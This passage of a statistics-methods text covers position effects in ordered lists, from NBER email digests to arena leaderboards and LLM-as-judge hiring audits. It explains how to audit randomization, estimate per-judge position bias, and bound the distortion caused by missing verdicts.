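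The true percentages are slightly higher because the regressions used logarithms. A coefficient of 0.328 for views means that the first paper got $e^{0.328} = 1.39$ times as many views, or 39% more. It also got about 34% more downloads and 31% more citations. The citation effect is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 69%.

This is a position effect, since subscribers see all the papers in one email. The last paper also received more views and downloads than expected from its place in the list. Feenberg and colleagues think busy readers skim the list and notice mainly the most prominent places. Novarese and Wilson had earlier found that first place also increased downloads on a different mailing list, but that list normally put the papers with the highest estimated value first, so its readers had a good reason to start at the top.

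In the period studied, the NBER listed papers in the order in which staff finished checking them. This order was not random, though Feenberg and colleagues call it "effectively random". They ran a test similar to the one on the California recall and found that first place was unrelated to the number of authors, their previous output or whether one of them was highly cited. But papers delayed by the staff's checks were more likely to come first, by about 2 percentage points for each day of delay.

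The regressions adjust for the delay and the day of submission, and neither was related to citations. This makes serious bias unlikely, but the conclusion depends on the delayed papers being otherwise similar to the rest. Reshuffling each week's list on a computer would be a quasi-randomization test.

About half of the subscribers had chosen to receive only certain topics, so a paper in fifth place on the full list could be first on theirs. This probably makes the measured effect smaller than the real one.

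The NBER began randomizing the order of papers in its weekly list in September 2015. Feenberg and colleagues expect this to remove a source of bias in judging papers by their citations, but it only gives each paper an equal chance of coming first. If all subscribers receive the same random order, one paper each week still gets the extra readers. Shuffling the list separately for each subscriber would share first place almost equally among the papers. It would also give researchers thousands of random draws a week instead of one.

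## Records of deployed evaluations, where randomization can break

Many evaluation systems already shuffle the items they show and keep the results, so an auditor may be able to measure position effects without a new experiment. As with the ballot lotteries, the analysis depends on exactly what was randomized. It also depends on what the system recorded, especially when it received no verdict.

### Arenas and leaderboards

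Copilot Arena, an add-on for a code editor, shows a programmer two suggested completions. Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, randomized which model's completion came on top, and logged the order along with a user ID and each model's response time. In three months they collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users.

In an early post covering over 10,000 comparisons, Arena, the organization behind the leaderboard, reported that 82% of accepted completions were the top one. If order didn't matter, chance would keep this share within about one percentage point of 50%. Arena believes users were reading the completions because they took a median of seven seconds to choose, but someone can press Tab after reading only the first.

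Randomizing the order stops this preference from favouring any one model, but the differences between models' win rates still shrink, as they do when averaging over both orders. If the models are evenly matched, an 82% share implies a $\beta$ of about 1.5. At that value, a model that would otherwise win 73% of the time wins only 65%.

The preference for the top slot also varied by model. Users accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86.7% of the time when it was on top and 23.4% when it was at the bottom, compared with 85% and 12.8% for Gemini Flash. If a single $\beta$ applied to all models, Claude's lead would be about the same in both slots, but it was 2 points on top and 11 at the bottom.

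Other evaluations show much smaller effects. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* shuffles the answers separately for every judge call. Across 15,000 rankings of five answers, each slot received between 17.9% and 22.4% of the top ranks. With a fresh shuffle per call, chance would rarely move a slot's share more than 0.7 percentage points from 20%, so the effect is real.

In *SocialArena* (2026), where people compare models' social skills in role-play, option B got 43.63% of the votes and option A 39.23%, so B won 52.7% of the decisive votes. That share would differ significantly from 50% at the 5% level if there were about 1,360 or more decisive votes, provided a fair coin decided which answer was B.

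### Audits of hiring models

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models as screeners of job applicants, using 210 resumes they wrote for 14 jobs rather than employers' logs. Each model compared pairs of resumes in both orders and groups of four in all 24 orders. All four models picked the stronger resume more often when it came second, Nemotron-3-Ultra 58% more often and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. In groups of four, the strongest resume did best when it came last.

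When the stronger resume came first, these two models picked it less than half the time. But the models could also call ties, so this doesn't establish Roy and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker resume was more likely to win in that order.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found an effect in the opposite direction. Five models ranked four applicants at a time for jobs, loans or emergency care, and the first applicant listed gained 0.11 places in the ranking (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). In standard deviations, this was about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The design put each racial group equally often in each list position and at each level of quality, so a position effect couldn't be mistaken for a racial one.

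The answers a judge is allowed to give can matter as much as the order. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) ran 41,717 comparisons between resumes that differed in only one section. The nine models overwhelmingly picked the first candidate when they had to choose, but seven of them called a tie at least 94% of the time when ties were allowed. Logs from a system that forbids ties may therefore show a strong position effect that applies mostly to near-identical candidates.

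In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) avoided position effects within a presentation by showing each profile alone and asking for a yes or no. They used 24,024 paired postings for each of 14 models. This design can't show how the same models would treat an applicant in a list.

### Estimating a position effect for each judge

*DIAL* is a method for combining many AI verdicts with a few human ones. It uses the logistic formula from the first section, with separate quality scores and a separate position effect $\beta$ for each judge.

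This formula can separate position from quality even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a website always lists models A, B and C alphabetically. The log-odds that the first model wins are 1.5 for A against B, 1.5 for B against C, and 2.5 for A against C. In the formula, A's lead in quality over C must equal its lead over B plus B's lead over C. Adding the first two numbers and subtracting the third therefore cancels the quality scores and leaves $\beta = 0.5$.

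Randomization-based inference can't isolate position bias if every model is compared with only one baseline, which always comes second. The position effect then raises every model's score by the same amount, exactly as a weaker baseline would, and collecting more verdicts won't distinguish the two.

Even in the alphabetical example, the estimate comes from the formula, not from a random draw. A judge with no position effect could produce the same three numbers if its preferences didn't add up the way the formula assumes.

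To test the method, the DIAL team had 21 AI judges compare stored answers in both orders. The answers came from three collections with human labels:

| Collection | Labelled pairs | Models compared | AI verdicts | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 7,738 | 20 | 321,668 | 6.6% |
| MT-Bench | 1,199 | 6 | 49,172 | 6.7% |
| PandaLM | 945 | 5 | 39,324 | 11.1% |

They then deliberately unbalanced the order of the models. For the five judges most sensitive to order, they kept every verdict with the models in a standard order and only 5% of those with the models swapped. A method that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became markedly worse at predicting held-out human choices. Adding eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time worsened its predictions further, along with those of a version of DIAL without position effects. The full version of DIAL stayed stable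 on all three collections.

A simple case shows why imbalance does this. Suppose two models are equally good and $\beta = 1$, so whichever comes first wins 73% of the time. A method that ignores order will credit model A with these win rates:

| A comes first | A's apparent win rate |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% |
| 75% | 62% |
| 95% | 71% |

In simulations where one model of each pair came first 75% of the time, DIAL's estimates of $\beta$ had a typical error of 0.039, compared with 0.68 for methods that ignored order. Those methods assume that $\beta$ is zero, so their error is only the typical size of the true effects.

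The main weakness is the single $\beta$ per judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found position bias more noticeable on open-ended questions such as writing tasks. When the effect varied between pairs in the DIAL simulations, with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the average effect rose from 0.039 to 0.114. The ranking also became less accurate, but it was still better than the ranking from a method that omits position effects.

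### How a random order fails

The simplest failure is that nobody records the order or the record is ambiguous, like the letters "A" and "B" in Yagubyan's data. With an AI judge, the auditor can rerun the comparisons in both orders if the answers were saved and the same version of the judge is still available. With human votes, the missing order information can't be recovered.

A fixed order that follows quality can be worse than no record of the order. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. Its first test always put the preferred reply first, so an evaluator that always chose the first reply would have scored 100%. With more training, measured accuracy peaked at 95.2% and then fell to 62.4%, and these changes tracked how strongly the evaluator favoured the first reply.

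Randomization can also fail unnoticed when a program resets its random number generator to the same seed before each item. Every item then gets the same order, and the whole log contains only one random draw. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) acknowledges a related problem in a system that solves visual puzzles. The system's judge runs three times but receives the candidate solutions in the same fixed order each time, so the runs may agree partly because they share a position effect.

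Some systems choose the next comparison based on earlier verdicts. This doesn't by itself invalidate the coin-flip test. If a fair coin sets the order after the system has chosen the pair and both answers exist, the answer shown first still wins with probability 1/2 under the sharp null, whatever happened before. But the auditor must fix the number of comparisons in advance, and the average effect describes only the kinds of pairs the system chose.

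LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a harder case. After a vote, the user can ask a follow-up question, which two newly drawn models answer. Normally both models get the previous winner's answer as context. But if the user called a tie or rejected both answers, each new model gets the earlier answer from its own side. Moving a model from left to right then changes both the context it gets and where its answer appears.

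An auditor could leave out these comparisons and cluster the standard errors by session. The dependence on earlier votes also matters for the leaderboard, since Arena names it as a main contributor to changes in scores.

### When missing verdicts depend on order

The study of prompts and orders by Feng, Meng and colleagues includes an extreme case of missing verdicts. On JudgeBench, 81.74% of Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs (about 3,140 of 3,840) were invalid. More than half of all calls stopped at the 512-token limit. With the same limit, fewer than 1% of its outputs were invalid on LLMBar, another test set.

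Feng, Meng and colleagues kept "invalid" as a separate outcome and treated it as evidence about the output format rather than the judge's preferences. Their invalid rate combines the two orders, so it doesn't show whether order affected how often the outcome was invalid.

If it did, dropping the invalid outputs could create a false position effect. Suppose a judge would prefer the same answer in either order in all of 200 pairs, and a coin happens to put its favourite first in exactly 100. The judge discusses the answers in turn, and runs out of tokens 40% of the time when its favourite comes second:

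| Judge's favourite | Pairs | Valid verdicts | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes first | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Comes second | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Among the valid verdicts, the first answer wins 100 of 160 (62.5%), with a p-value of about 0.002. The test correctly detects an effect of order on the log, but order affected only whether the judge finished, not which answer it preferred.

Something similar happened in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which gave judges pairs where the scoring criteria favoured different answers. Mistral-Small-24B usually declined to choose. It picked the answer favoured by most criteria 119 times in the original order and 129 times after the swap. It did so only when that answer came first, and the two sets of pairs did not overlap. If we drop the pairs it declined, its choices fit both a judge that always picks the first answer and one that always follows the majority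 of criteria.

### Checks and worst-case bounds

An auditor can start by counting how often each model came first. In 10,000 presentations, a fair coin will usually put a given model first between 4,900 and 5,100 times. A count in this range doesn't prove that the order was random, because strict alternation would give exactly 5,000. The auditor should therefore also look for patterns over time.

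Next, the auditor can do a placebo check, as in the ballot studies, by comparing the two orders on traits fixed before the draw, such as topic, language and answer length. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit shows how an accidental imbalance can mislead. When they reworded the instructions, the results for Black and White applicants seemed to change by 0.32. But the applications with Black names in that test had been weaker from the start, with ratings averaging 2.96 against 3.39. On the same applications, the change was 0.01.

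Missing verdicts need a separate check for whether they are more common in one order than the other. In the DIAL data from Chatbot Arena, dropping ties left 150,299 verdicts in one order and 150,170 in the other, a difference well within what chance would produce.

Equal rates of missing verdicts in the two orders don't rule out a problem. If the judge in the 200-pair example prefers the new model in half of the pairs, 20% of verdicts are missing whether the new model comes first or second. We can detect the problem only by comparing pairs where the *better* answer came first with pairs where it came second, which requires human labels or some other measure of quality.

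The auditor can also calculate how much the missing verdicts could matter at most. Let $F$ be the number of first-place wins, $m$ the number of missing verdicts and $n$ the total number of presentations, leaving ties aside. If every missing verdict had gone to the second answer, or every one to the first, the first-place rate would be at one end of this range:

$$\frac{F}{n} \;\le\; \text{first-place rate} \;\le\; \frac{F+m}{n}.$$

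In the example, the range is 50% to 70%, and the true rate is 50%. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to roughly 43% to 76%. For a test, the auditor fills in the missing verdicts in whatever way gives the largest p-value. Here that means 100 wins for each slot, so the apparent effect disappears.

The range is as wide as the share of missing verdicts. If more than half are missing, it includes 50% whatever the remaining verdicts are, so it can't show which slot the judge favours. With 81.74% missing, the range is about 82 points wide. The best remedy is to rerun the failed calls with a higher token limit. If 30 of the 40 missing verdicts in the example were recovered, the range would be 5 points wide.

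### Logs without a recorded draw

If nobody recorded how the order was randomized, a log can show that one slot won more often, but not why. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model on political science comparisons, presenting each pair in both orders. It did not compare the resulting position effects with those of previously published models, because those models were each given the pairs in only one order, which confounds position with quality.

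A later randomized sample can help, but only with extra assumptions. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers rated AI output, and the first wave of ratings was in non-random order. The study uses a regression and a second, randomized wave to adjust the first. Part of the adjustment adds the average gap between the two waves to the earlier ratings. If the workers or tasks also differed between waves, this removes real differences along with any position effect.

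An auditor who doesn't know the assignment mechanism cannot compute a Neyman variance estimate, and reshuffling the recorded orders gives only a quasi-randomization test. If the original code and seed survive, however, the auditor can regenerate the orders, check them against any saved displays, and use the code to draw new orders for a randomization test.
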